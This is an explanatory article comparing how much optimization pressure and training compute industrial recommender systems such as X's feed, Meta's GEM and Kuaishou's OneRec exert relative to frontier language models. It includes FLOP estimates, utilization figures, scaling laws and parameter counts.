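# How much optimization pressure industrial recommender systems exert compared with frontier language models

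## What are the two kinds of system, and what does "optimization pressure" mean?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a person from a very large number of posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements. Facebook's news feed, the YouTube home page and Netflix are standard examples. A language model is software that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next, and a frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose ones available at a given time. Engineers build both by machine learning, which means they choose something measurable rather than write out rules for a good feed or a good paragraph. A computer then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on that measure.

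Most arguments about AI risk concern language models. Some writers think recommenders deserve at least as much attention, because they reach billions of people and companies keep tuning them based on what those people click on. In AI safety terms, such systems exert strong optimization pressure. But optimization pressure has no standard unit, and either recommenders or language models can rank higher depending on what one counts.

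### One request to a recommender

X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow a request through it in some detail. X (2026) describes the steps in the notes to its May release.

When someone opens the app, the server fetches their recent activity (likes, replies and shares) and the list of accounts they follow. The retrieval stage then narrows a huge catalogue to a pool of candidates. It takes recent posts from followed accounts straight from memory. To find posts by strangers, one neural network converts the person's history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another network does the same for every post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. This test is rough, but it takes little enough computation to run across the whole site. Filters then remove duplicates,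 old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

Ranking, the next stage, is slower and more careful. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, takes in the person's history together with each candidate and estimates how likely the person is to do various things with it. (X adapted this one from Grok-1, an openly released language model.) The May notes list fifteen such actions. Liking, replying and clicking are among them, as are watching a video and lingering on a post, and so are reactions nobody wants, such as muting the author or filing a report. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one score per post:

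score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The weights for unwelcome reactions are negative. The May notes gave no values, but X released the weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, lists some of them: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, −234 for a report, and 0.004 for each predicted second spent on the post. By the blogger's count, the model now makes about sixty predictions per post.

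An example with invented probabilities shows how such weights affect ranking. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. Post B is more provocative, with a 6% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report. Without the report term, B would rank first, with 0.18 to A's 0.10. But the one-in-2,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.117, which lowers B's score to 0.063 and puts it below A.

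The code then adjusts the scores. For example, it multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It selects fifty posts from a few thousand candidates, and 35 reach the feed. The extra fifteen allow for posts that a final check removes for spam or violence. Commenters on Slashdot pointed out that outsiders cannot verify that X's servers run the published code. The release is good evidence of how such a system works, but weaker evidence of what any particular user saw.

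The person scrolls past the first post, spends forty seconds on the second, and likes the fourth. The platform logs all this, including the posts that got no reaction. Every logged post can become a training example that pairs an input (this person, this post, this moment) with what the person did.

Training compares that outcome with the prediction and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual formula is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model gave a like a 10% chance and the person liked the post, the loss is 2.3. If the person ignored it, the loss is 0.11, because the model gave that outcome a 90% chance. The computer then works out which way to move each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to lower the loss. It moves each one slightly, so the next feed comes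 from a slightly different model. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total over all of training is the model's training compute.

Much of the public evidence on large recommenders concerns three systems that each differ from this outline in some way. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents Meta's HSTU generative recommenders, which treat a person's actions as a sequence and predict the next ones, much as a language model does with words. GEM, which Meta launched in 2025 for advertising on Facebook and Instagram, is a very large model that passes on what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, merges retrieval and ranking into a single model that generates the identifiers of the videos to show (*OneRec Technical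 Report*, 2025).

### A frontier language model in the same terms

Most of a language model's training happens before the public uses it. In pretraining, the model takes in text split into tokens (short words and fragments of longer ones) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is again −ln p. The right answer is the next token in something a person already wrote, so pretraining needs no responses from users. Zhai and colleagues give totals of 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 15 trillion for Meta's later Llama 3.

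A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers add preference training. People, or sometimes other models, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developers fit a separate reward model to those choices. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. The same method works on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. After release, the model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, and whatever the developer learns from their conversations goes into a later version.

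Meta says its engineers train GEM continuously on new data, "unlike in large language models". According to Zhai and colleagues, a language model chooses from a fixed list of around 100,000 tokens, while a large recommender has to handle a constantly changing list of billions of items.

Reinforcement learning has played a fairly small role in recommenders. A ranking model like X's only predicts how users will respond to posts, and a later sorting step selects which posts to show. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* says that reinforcement learning had shown limited impact in older recommender designs, and it presents the use of reinforcement learning in OneRec as one of the main advances.

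Both kinds of system rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that a system optimizes in place of what people want. X's weighted sum is a proxy, and so is a reward model's score. Neither X nor its users want a high weighted sum for its own sake. Kuaishou's engineers say that what counts as a good recommendation is not well defined, and that their platform has hundreds of competing goals, which come from users, video creators and the platform itself.

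### Where the comparison comes from

Worry about proxies first brought recommenders into discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, that platforms optimize clicks, time spent and daily users, which correlate only weakly with what people care about. They wrote that "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world" pushes those metrics up, counting thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power as part of that process, along with the learning algorithms. They argued that better recommenders would help users, and that working on them would give alignment researchers practice on a widely deployed system with quick feedback about what works.

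They estimated the size of the problem from the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which was roughly 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. If better-aligned recommenders improved that time by 1%, the existing ones were causing the loss of the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov added a note professing "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". In October 2021, after a reader objected, the post was updated to say that the evidence for concrete harms was quite weak and speculative, but that the main argument did not depend on them. The estimate multiplies exposure by a guess about harm and does not measure how hard the systems were optimizing. Vendrov continued this work with other researchers in *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which described changes to real recommender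 systems and connected them with the wider problem of human values.

In October 2024, the blogger Ani N compared recommenders directly with language models in *Spooky Recommendation System Scaling*. Ani N was responding to Meta's generative recommenders, which showed a scaling law, meaning that their quality improved steadily with the computation used to train them. Similar laws had persuaded companies to build ever larger language models. Ani N argued that recommenders avoid three limits on language models. They need to produce only candidates for a person's next action, not a long text generated one token at a time. Their operators can train them directly on clicks, which earn money. And their data does not run out, because everything people do on a site adds to it. Ani N concluded that these models are "far more ruthlessly optimized than LLMs".

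That sentence is not based on any measurement. The three points are about how direct the objective is and how plentiful the data is, and a system could have a direct objective and plentiful data even if its owner optimized it only weakly. The point about objectives is also somewhat weaker now, because a language model trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks directly optimizes a measured result too.

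### Five things the phrase can mean

As a working definition, optimization pressure is how strongly and persistently a process selects outcomes that score well on a measured objective. The process includes the learning algorithm and, as Vendrov and Nixon assumed, the engineers who test changes to an app and keep the ones that raise watch time. The definition covers five quantities that we can at least try to measure separately: the effort spent in training, the information received from feedback, the speed of updating, the selection at the moment of use, and the effect on the world.

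Training effort, measured in FLOP, is the simplest to state. But it is an input, and how much it improves a system depends on the system's design. According to Zhai and colleagues, the older generation of recommenders generally improved with more data and much less reliably with more computation. A company could have used ten times the FLOP to train one of those and seen little improvement.

Feedback is hard to count. Meta describes billions of daily interactions between users and advertisements, in which clicks and purchases, the informative events, are very sparse. A decent model would already predict that users ignore most advertisements, so a billion ignored ones add little information. There is also no obvious way to compare an ignored advertisement with a token of text as a unit of feedback.

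Speed of updating is the delay between a user's action and the resulting change in the model's parameters. A recommender's feed can also shift with the user's mood without any change in parameters, because recent behaviour is part of the model's input. OneRec, for example, takes in a user's last 20 interactions in detail and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. Language models similarly adapt to what a user typed earlier in the conversation.

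How strongly a system selects at the moment of use depends on how many alternatives it compares for each response and how few it keeps. A feed that shows 35 posts out of several thousand selects quite strongly. So does a language model that drafts many solutions and returns the one with the best score. Both can be measured on a common scale, in bits.

Effect on the world is what people do differently because of the system. Companies usually estimate it with an A/B test, which gives a random group of users a changed version and compares them with the rest. Meta credits GEM with increasing conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. Such figures measure only the outcome the company was aiming for, not whatever else changed for users.

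A system can be high on one of these quantities and low on another. The table compares two hypothetical systems. One is a small ranking model with 100 million parameters, which its owner updates every hour on 100 million logged posts. The other is a large language model with 100 billion parameters, which its developer trained once on 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per example. All the figures in the table are invented or calculated from the invented ones using this rule.

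| | Small ranking model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training effort | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, once |
| Feedback | 880 billion logged posts a year | 10 trillion tokens, once |
| Updating | every hour | none after release |
| Selection | 35 posts out of 3,000 | one answer, no alternatives |
| Effect | one more minute a day in the app for 100 million people | ten minutes of work saved a day for 1 million people |

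The language model is ahead by a factor of about 11,000 on training effort and, if a token and a logged post count equally, by a factor of about 11 on feedback. The ranking model is ahead on updating and selection. Neither is ahead overall on effect, because the language model changes each user's day more but the ranking model changes more users' days.

If the owner of the ranking model switches to one update a day on the same logged posts, the total FLOPs and the amount of feedback stay the same. But when a new style of clickbait catches on at nine in the morning, the model's predictions for it now stay out of date until midnight, whereas before they would have been updated by ten.

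Training compute and its effect on users are also only loosely linked in real systems. Kuaishou's engineers increased the FLOP of their recommendation model tenfold with OneRec, and the time people spent in the company's two apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. They rebuilt the whole design at the same time, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computation. A platform can also change everyone's feed without any training, by editing a weight in a configuration file. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's AI-assisted reading of X's code from early December 2026, reports that one such weight, on a predicted tap of "not interested", went from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

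## How much computation goes into training a production recommender?

A production recommender keeps training for as long as the company uses it, so its training compute is a rate, such as FLOPs per day. A language model's training run ends, and its developer can then add up all the FLOPs it used, from pretraining through reinforcement learning. To compare the two, we have to choose a period over which to total the recommender's compute.

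Zhai and colleagues scaled the computation of their streaming training to 365 days, and on that basis their largest test model came close to the total training computation of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. Those totals can be estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest LLaMA-2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8 × 10²³. In one of their experiments, Zhai and colleagues used between 64 and 256 Nvidia H100 chips for each training job. At an assumed 20% of peak speed, that many chips would perform between 4 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so the comparison is believable.

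In 2024, Meta was deploying recommenders about a thousand times as computationally complex as the ones before them, which was a large jump. But the original GPT-4, released in 2023, had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. That is at least ten times what the largest recommender in the paper would have used in a year.

### An estimate for Meta's GEM

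GEM is much bigger. In August 2026 Meta wrote that the model trains on several thousand latest-generation GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), and that its training FLOPs had grown fourfold in 12 months. Meta didn't disclose the exact number of GPUs, which chip it used, or the total FLOP. It reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 20–25%, which is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the model's own calculations use.

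With that figure, a rough estimate takes one line:

FLOP in a year = number of GPUs × peak speed × MFU × seconds in use

Suppose "several thousand" means 4,000. For the chip, Nvidia's B200 is a reasonable guess, because Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, used it to test another of Meta's advertising models. Its listed peak is 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so with an MFU of 22.5% and no interruptions:

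4,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.225 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Only the MFU comes from Meta. The peak speed is uncertain because chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. According to Meta, 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak of its newest GPUs and 4-bit arithmetic quadruples it. GEM mixes 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and Meta doesn't say which peak it used to calculate the MFU. If it used the 8-bit peak, GEM performs twice as many FLOP as in the base case.

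Another detail in Meta's account suggests a lower estimate. One of its optimized routines ran at 1,145 trillion 16-bit operations per second with the chip's main arithmetic units about 97% busy. That implies a practical ceiling of around 1,200 trillion, roughly half the B200's listed speed. Meta ran at least one of its other tests on power-capped chips, which could explain this. If Meta measured MFU against that ceiling rather than the listed speed, the estimate falls by almost half.

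GPUs also don't train continuously. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* that Meta's largest recommendation jobs had spent only 50–60% of their time training on new data. The researchers raised this to 85% for the largest job. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately, then all of them together.

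| Assumption changed | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| Base case | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2,000 GPUs | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 8,000 GPUs | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Peak speed of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Training 85% of the time | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Training 55% of the time | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Every low value, with 20% MFU | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Every high value, with 25% MFU | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

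If only one assumption is wrong, the result stays between about 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶. The lowest and highest estimates are more than thirtyfold apart, but the result reaches either one only if every assumption is wrong in the same direction.

The base case also reflects GEM's annual rate of compute use at the end of a year of fast growth. If that rate rose smoothly to four times its starting level, GEM used about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over those 12 months, or 54% of the final annual rate.

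Counting training examples instead of chips gives a partial check. Ding and colleagues write that Meta's largest advertising models train on tens of billions of examples a day. Hou and colleagues report that Kunlun uses 154.9 billion FLOP to make one prediction. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much, or about 465 billion FLOP. At 30 billion examples a day, a model with Kunlun's compute per example would use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, a twelfth of the base case for GEM. Both figures can be right if GEM does about 12 times as much arithmetic per example. That is plausible because some of GEM's user histories contain tens of thousands of events, while Kunlun's contain thousands at most. Still, the check is a reason to take the lower half of the table seriously.

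### An estimate for OneRec

Kuaishou disclosed more. In the *OneRec Technical Report*, its engineers describe 90 servers with eight "flagship" GPUs each, or 720 in all, running at an MFU of 23.7%. They don't name the chip. If its peak is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as an H100's, the cluster's daily output is:

720 × 10¹⁵ × 0.237 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

The system trains on about 18 billion examples a day. The version with 0.935 billion parameters had converged after about 100 billion examples, meaning that further training improved it only slowly. Training on that many examples takes five and a half days and about 8 × 10²² FLOP. If the GPUs were an older model such as Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the total would be closer to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Both totals assume that all 720 GPUs were training only this version.

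The usual rule for estimating a language model's training compute, six FLOP per parameter per token, gives far too low a figure for OneRec. In each example, OneRec is trained to predict three tokens that identify a video, so 100 billion examples contain 300 billion tokens to predict. The rule then gives 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the estimate from the hardware. It works for language models because they are trained to predict nearly every token they process. OneRec's main network processes about 400 positions of information about the user to predict three tokens, and the rule counts only those three.

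The hardware estimate also leaves out the separate machines that Kuaishou uses to generate possible videos for reinforcement learning. Kuaishou generates 512 for each user in a 1% sample, but doesn't give the size of these machines.

OneRec continues to train on live data after convergence. If the cluster kept up the same pace for a year, it would perform 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 66 times the compute needed for convergence. Estimates of a recommender's training compute should therefore state whether they cover training to convergence or a year of continuous training.

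### Why recommenders used so little of each chip

A few years ago these figures would have been much lower for the same number of GPUs, because recommenders used less of each GPU's peak computing capacity. Kuaishou's previous ranking model had a training MFU (model FLOPs utilization) of 4.6%. Hou and colleagues give a range of 3–15% for advanced recommenders that combine a user's history with other information, compared with 40–60% for language models.

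The main reason is that a chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations and involves 3*n*² numbers, including the result. With 4,096 rows, the chip does about 2,700 operations for every number it moves. With 64 rows, it does only 43 and may spend most of its time waiting for data. Language models consist mostly of large, regular multiplications. Recommenders combine hundreds or thousands of separate facts about the user, the item and the moment, which requires many small, oddly shaped multiplications.

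User histories also vary widely in length. Standard software pads the short ones with blanks until they match the longest in the batch, and Meta found that this could waste up to half the computation. Its engineers wrote routines that skip the blanks. They also moved some calculations to 8-bit arithmetic, but only where this didn't harm the predictions, because estimates of clicks and purchases are very sensitive to rounding.

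Hou and colleagues raised MFU from 17% to 37% on B200 GPUs with a set of such changes. No single change accounts for most of the gain. For example, removing the redesigned routine that adapts a user's history to the context lowered MFU only from 37% to 34%.

These figures are for a single GPU, which makes them look better than GEM's 20–25%. Meta calculates GEM's MFU by multiplying its single-GPU value by the share of that performance that remains when thousands of GPUs work together. If GEM reached Kunlun's 37% on one GPU, that share would be between 54% and 68%. Much of the loss comes from GPUs waiting for the slowest one, because they exchange results at every step. The GPU with the longest histories typically had about 15% more work than the average. Meta's engineers now sort small batches by length and pair the heaviest with the lightest, which made training about 4% faster.

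Some of the improvements reduce the number of FLOP. A transformer's ordinary attention step compares every event in a user's history with every other, which takes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 events. GEM now compares events only within blocks of 64, which takes 640,000 comparisons, and Meta reports no loss of quality. Hou and colleagues let alternate layers of Kunlun skip part of the work, which removed about 43% of the FLOP with no measurable effect on its predictions. A company that makes such changes can report less training compute for an equally good recommender.

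### How restarts waste time

MFU describes a job only while it is training. Ding and colleagues account for the rest of the job's time by measuring "effective training time", the share of a job's total duration that it spends learning from new data.

Before their changes, a typical job on 128 GPUs lasted 151.5 minutes, of which 90 were effective training. Compilation, in which software translates the model into fast instructions for the chip, took 30 minutes. Setting up the training program took another 15, and waiting for the GPUs took six. Together, these three steps took 51 minutes, a third of the job. The same 51 minutes would be only 0.2% of a three-week training run for a language model.

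Recommender training jobs go through this startup delay often. A job may have to restart because a machine fails, a more urgent job takes its GPUs, or engineers want to train on a new window of data. With three restarts in a day, the job goes through the startup four times and can lose up to 204 minutes, or 3,400 GPU-hours on 1,000 GPUs. It also has to repeat any training done since the last saved copy of the model.

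Most of the remedies are ordinary engineering. Compilation used to wait for the first batch of real data. The engineers now supply a fake batch of the right shape, so compilation can run while the real data loads. They also save the compiled instructions for reuse after a restart. In one test, these and related changes cut compilation time from 34 minutes to four. Jobs also used to hold their GPUs while preparing the finished model for users, which doesn't need GPUs. Moving that work to other machines freed the GPUs about half an hour sooner.

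Ding and colleagues tested all the changes together on six models, interrupting each 10-to-12-hour job twice. Effective training time rose from between 59% and 85% to between 80% and 93%. The individual results are rough because they ran each model only once before and once after the changes, on clusters shared with other teams. The average across Meta's fleet of more than 500 models also rose over six months, from about 80% to above 90%, though the mix of models changed during that time.

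These gains help explain how GEM's training compute could quadruple in a year. Meta says GEM's MFU doubled. If its effective training time also rose from 55% to 85%, the two improvements would have multiplied its compute by 3.1 on the same chips. Meta would then have needed only about 30% more hardware capacity for the fourfold increase, and its chip purchases would have been a poor guide to that growth for outsiders.

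### What extra computation buys

Normalized entropy (NE) is the usual measure of whether any of this makes a recommender better. It is the model's prediction loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate. If users click on 2% of advertisements, always predicting 2% gives an average loss of 0.098. A model with an average loss of 0.078 has an NE of 0.80, and a perfect model has an NE of zero.

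Hou and colleagues propose a scaling law for it:

NE(C) = NE₀ − η log(C/C₀)

Here C is the compute, C₀ is a starting amount, NE₀ is the score at that amount, and η (eta) is how much the score improves each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. If going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers NE by 0.003, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ lowers it by another 0.003 but takes ten times as much compute. The law can't hold forever, since NE would eventually fall below zero. Hou and colleagues compared designs that used from about 6 billion to 180 billion FLOP per example, only a thirtyfold range. Zhai and colleagues reported steady scaling over a range of about a thousandfold.

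Hou and colleagues don't publish a value for η, but they report that Kunlun's is about twice that of InterFormer, an earlier Meta design. The same increase in computation therefore improves Kunlun's predictions about twice as much. Without the value of η, outsiders can't calculate how much GEM's fourfold growth improved its predictions.

The improvements look tiny in these units but are worth a lot to a company. Zhai and colleagues consider a fall of 0.001 in NE significant because it generally improves Meta's main business metrics by about 0.5%. This rule seems accurate to within a factor of about two. In one of their tests, NE for the main type of engagement fell by 0.0137, which predicts a gain of about 7% in the corresponding metric. The actual gain in the A/B test was 12.4%. NE for the main type of consumption fell by 0.0197, which predicts a gain of almost 10%, but the actual gain was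 4.4%. Kunlun fits the rule better. At the largest size, its NE was 0.0029 lower than InterFormer's, which predicts a gain of about 1.5%. Hou and colleagues report 1.2% after deployment, though they don't say exactly what they measured or whether the deployed model replaced InterFormer everywhere.

Extra training examples also bring diminishing returns. Most of OneRec's improvement came from its first 10 billion examples, which the platform produces in about 13 hours. The model kept improving beyond 100 billion examples, but slowly.

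### The newest frontier language models

As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is eight times the base case for a year of GEM and almost twice the highest value in the table above.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic recently said most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, along with the computation used to generate answers during it. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers "most" of the Claude models released this year, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

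Estimates for those are guesses. Nesov works with 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷, which is close to the long-term trend. Companies do depart from that trend, however. Each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times the size of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke with it, as the AI newsletter Transformer recounts in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

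| System | What the figure covers | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec, 0.935 billion parameters | training until convergence | 8 × 10²² |
| Largest model tested by Zhai and colleagues | one year | about 3–8 × 10²³ |
| OneRec's training cluster | one year | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| GEM | one year | 6 × 10²⁵ (8 × 10²⁴ to 2.8 × 10²⁶) |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | one model, with reinforcement learning | at most 10²⁶ |
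| Grok 4 | one model | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The best-documented large recommender therefore probably uses about as much compute in a year as a fairly typical frontier language model uses in total, and less than the largest ones. It doesn't seem to be catching up. GEM's fourfold growth in a year is close to the trend for frontier language models, which Epoch AI estimates at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

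The figures for language models share some of GEM's problems. Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement doesn't specify the number format, so its FLOP could be 8-bit or 16-bit. He also guesses that new methods made each FLOP of pretraining about three times as productive in 2026, in which case a model trained this year with 10²⁶ FLOP could match an older one trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

### One run and one year

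Comparing a year of GEM with one language model favours the recommender in one respect, because a language model's training run usually takes less than a year. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 days, the developer performs 10²⁴ FLOP a day, almost six times GEM's rate in the base case, and can then start on another model. Runs have been getting longer, though, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times.

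A bigger difference is that all the computation in a language model's run goes into one set of parameters, while much of a recommender's goes into replacing knowledge that has gone out of date, since new posts appear, fashions change and old advertising campaigns end. OneRec's cluster could repeat the training to convergence 66 times in a year, but nobody would expect the December model to be 66 times as well trained as the January one. Compute to convergence is probably the better figure to compare with a language model's run when asking how good a recommender can get. The annual figure is more useful for judging how much effort a company puts into keeping its predictions accurate.

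The two kinds of training are also becoming harder to tell apart. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining existing models and release successive versions along the way. If three versions share the same 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of early training, adding up their totals counts that training three times. Counting FLOP per year would avoid this problem for language models too.

### One model and a whole company

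GEM is only one model. Ding and colleagues tracked more than 500 models at Meta, but they explicitly withhold the total computing capacity of that fleet.

The six models that Ding and colleagues tested give some idea of the total. They ran on between 8 and 256 GPUs each, or about 100 on average. If 500 models each used 100 H100s all year at an MFU of 10%, together they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half times the base case for GEM. This estimate could be far too high, because the tested models were chosen for using a lot of GPU time, and many others probably need much less or train only occasionally. It could also be too low, because a few very large models might account for most of the total.

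Adding up the training computation for all of a company's recommendation models is a reasonable way to measure the company's effort, but a less reasonable way to measure how hard any one feed is optimized, because many of the models predict different things for different products. A fair comparison with a language-model company would also have to include everything that company trains besides its flagship, such as small models, experiments and failed runs.

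Public databases of AI models don't settle how much computation goes into training recommenders, because their compilers mainly look for other kinds of model. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, then used language tests such as MMLU and chatbot leaderboards to find lesser-known developers. The first search could in principle find a recommender, since several of those companies run enormous ones. But Meta has not released GEM, its advertising model, or published the model's total compute, and advertising models have no MMLU scores. Epoch AI also says its counts of large models cover only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate. A recommender's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it is small. Training GEM very probably takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, since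 only the lowest combination of assumptions gives a smaller figure.

Estimates of the total computing used by language-model companies are starting to appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, for training and for running finished models. A similar estimate for recommenders would have to separate the chips that companies such as Meta and Google use to train feed and advertising models from those they use to train language models.

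## What do trillions of parameters mean in a recommender?

Meta says GEM has trillions of parameters, which puts it in the same range as the largest language models with published sizes. But nearly all of these are embedding parameters, the entries in large lookup tables, and each prediction uses only a tiny fraction of them. GEM's dense parameters, the network weights that process the looked-up entries, number only in the billions.

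### How an embedding table works

A video's ID is an arbitrary number that contains no information about the video, so a recommender keeps a table with a row of, say, 512 numbers for each video. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them until videos that appeal to the same people have similar rows. Users, authors and advertisers can have rows too. To make a prediction, the model looks up the rows it needs and passes them to the network.

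Zhai and colleagues give an example of how much memory this takes. With 10 billion items and 512 numbers in each row, the table contains:

10¹⁰ × 512 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹² parameters

At four bytes each, five trillion parameters take up about 20 terabytes. Adam, the usual training method, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to about 60 terabytes, or the memory of about 750 H100s. Zhai and colleagues cut GPU memory use from 12 bytes per parameter to two by moving the averages to ordinary computer memory and using a more compact version of Adam.

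Each prediction uses very little of the table. The longest user histories tested had 8,192 entries, and looking up a row for each one retrieves 4.2 million numbers, less than a millionth of the 5.1 trillion. A lookup requires almost no arithmetic, whereas the network multiplies each dense parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Doubling the number of rows therefore doubles the memory but leaves the computation per prediction about the same, while doubling the dense parameters usually increases both.

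A model trained to pick the next item from a whole catalogue is an exception, because during training it has to compare its output with every item's row. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) calculates the training compute for a small example network at Netflix. With a million items, training took 12.6 billion FLOP per token, where a token is one event in a user's history. Comparing the output with only 1% of the wrong items, and using vectors an eighth as long, cut this to 0.36 billion.

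Language models also have embedding tables, but small ones. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives exact counts for a language model with 31.75 billion parameters. Its input embedding table has about 163,000 rows of 2,688 numbers each, for a total of 438 million parameters, or 1.4% of the model.

The size of a recommender's table also depends on how engineers store it. They often use a formula called a hash to assign IDs to a limited number of rows, so some unrelated items share a row. Meta (2026) describes a trade-off in sizing the tables of its Adaptive Ranking Model, which selects ads on Instagram. Tables that are too small make predictions worse because of this sharing, while tables that are too large cause the model to overfit, meaning that it learns noise in its training data. Meta also removes unused rows and lets several kinds of information share a table. *TGR*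 (2026) reports that Tencent's engineers compress their tables by storing each number in eight bits and by double hashing, which combines two shared rows for each ID.

A music recommender at the Russian company Yandex covers millions of items with only 512,000 rows of 256 numbers, or about 130 million parameters. It looks up three rows for each item, so many items can share a row and still be represented differently (Khrylchenko, Matveev and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters*). OneRec does something similar with the three tokens that identify a video. If each token has 8,192 possible values, 24,576 rows can represent about 550 billion combinations. A company could therefore change its recommender's parameter count by a large factor without changing how many items it covers.

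### What companies have disclosed

Few companies publish both counts. Kuaishou keeps OneRec's embedding tables on separate parameter servers, and the 0.935 billion parameters of its main version don't seem to include them, because the layer sizes in the *OneRec Technical Report* account for roughly that number by themselves. The later *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters. For ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-billion-parameter model for advertisements on Douyin and a 7-billion-parameter one in live use, with embeddings explicitly excluded from both figures.

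| System | Total parameters | Embedding parameters | Dense parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU (Meta) | 1.5 trillion | nearly all, exact number undisclosed | about 176 million in the largest reported encoder |
| GEM (Meta) | trillions, exact number undisclosed | trillions | billions |
| Adaptive Ranking Model (Meta) | around 1 trillion | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| OneRec (Kuaishou) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 0.015 to 2.6 billion |
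| OneRec-V2 (Kuaishou) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 0.1 to 8 billion, with 1 billion in live use |
| Yandex's largest test model | 1.14 billion | 0.13 billion | 1.01 billion |
| Netflix's largest test model | undisclosed | undisclosed | 1 billion |
| TokenMixer-Large (ByteDance) | undisclosed | undisclosed | up to 15 billion, with 7 billion in live use |

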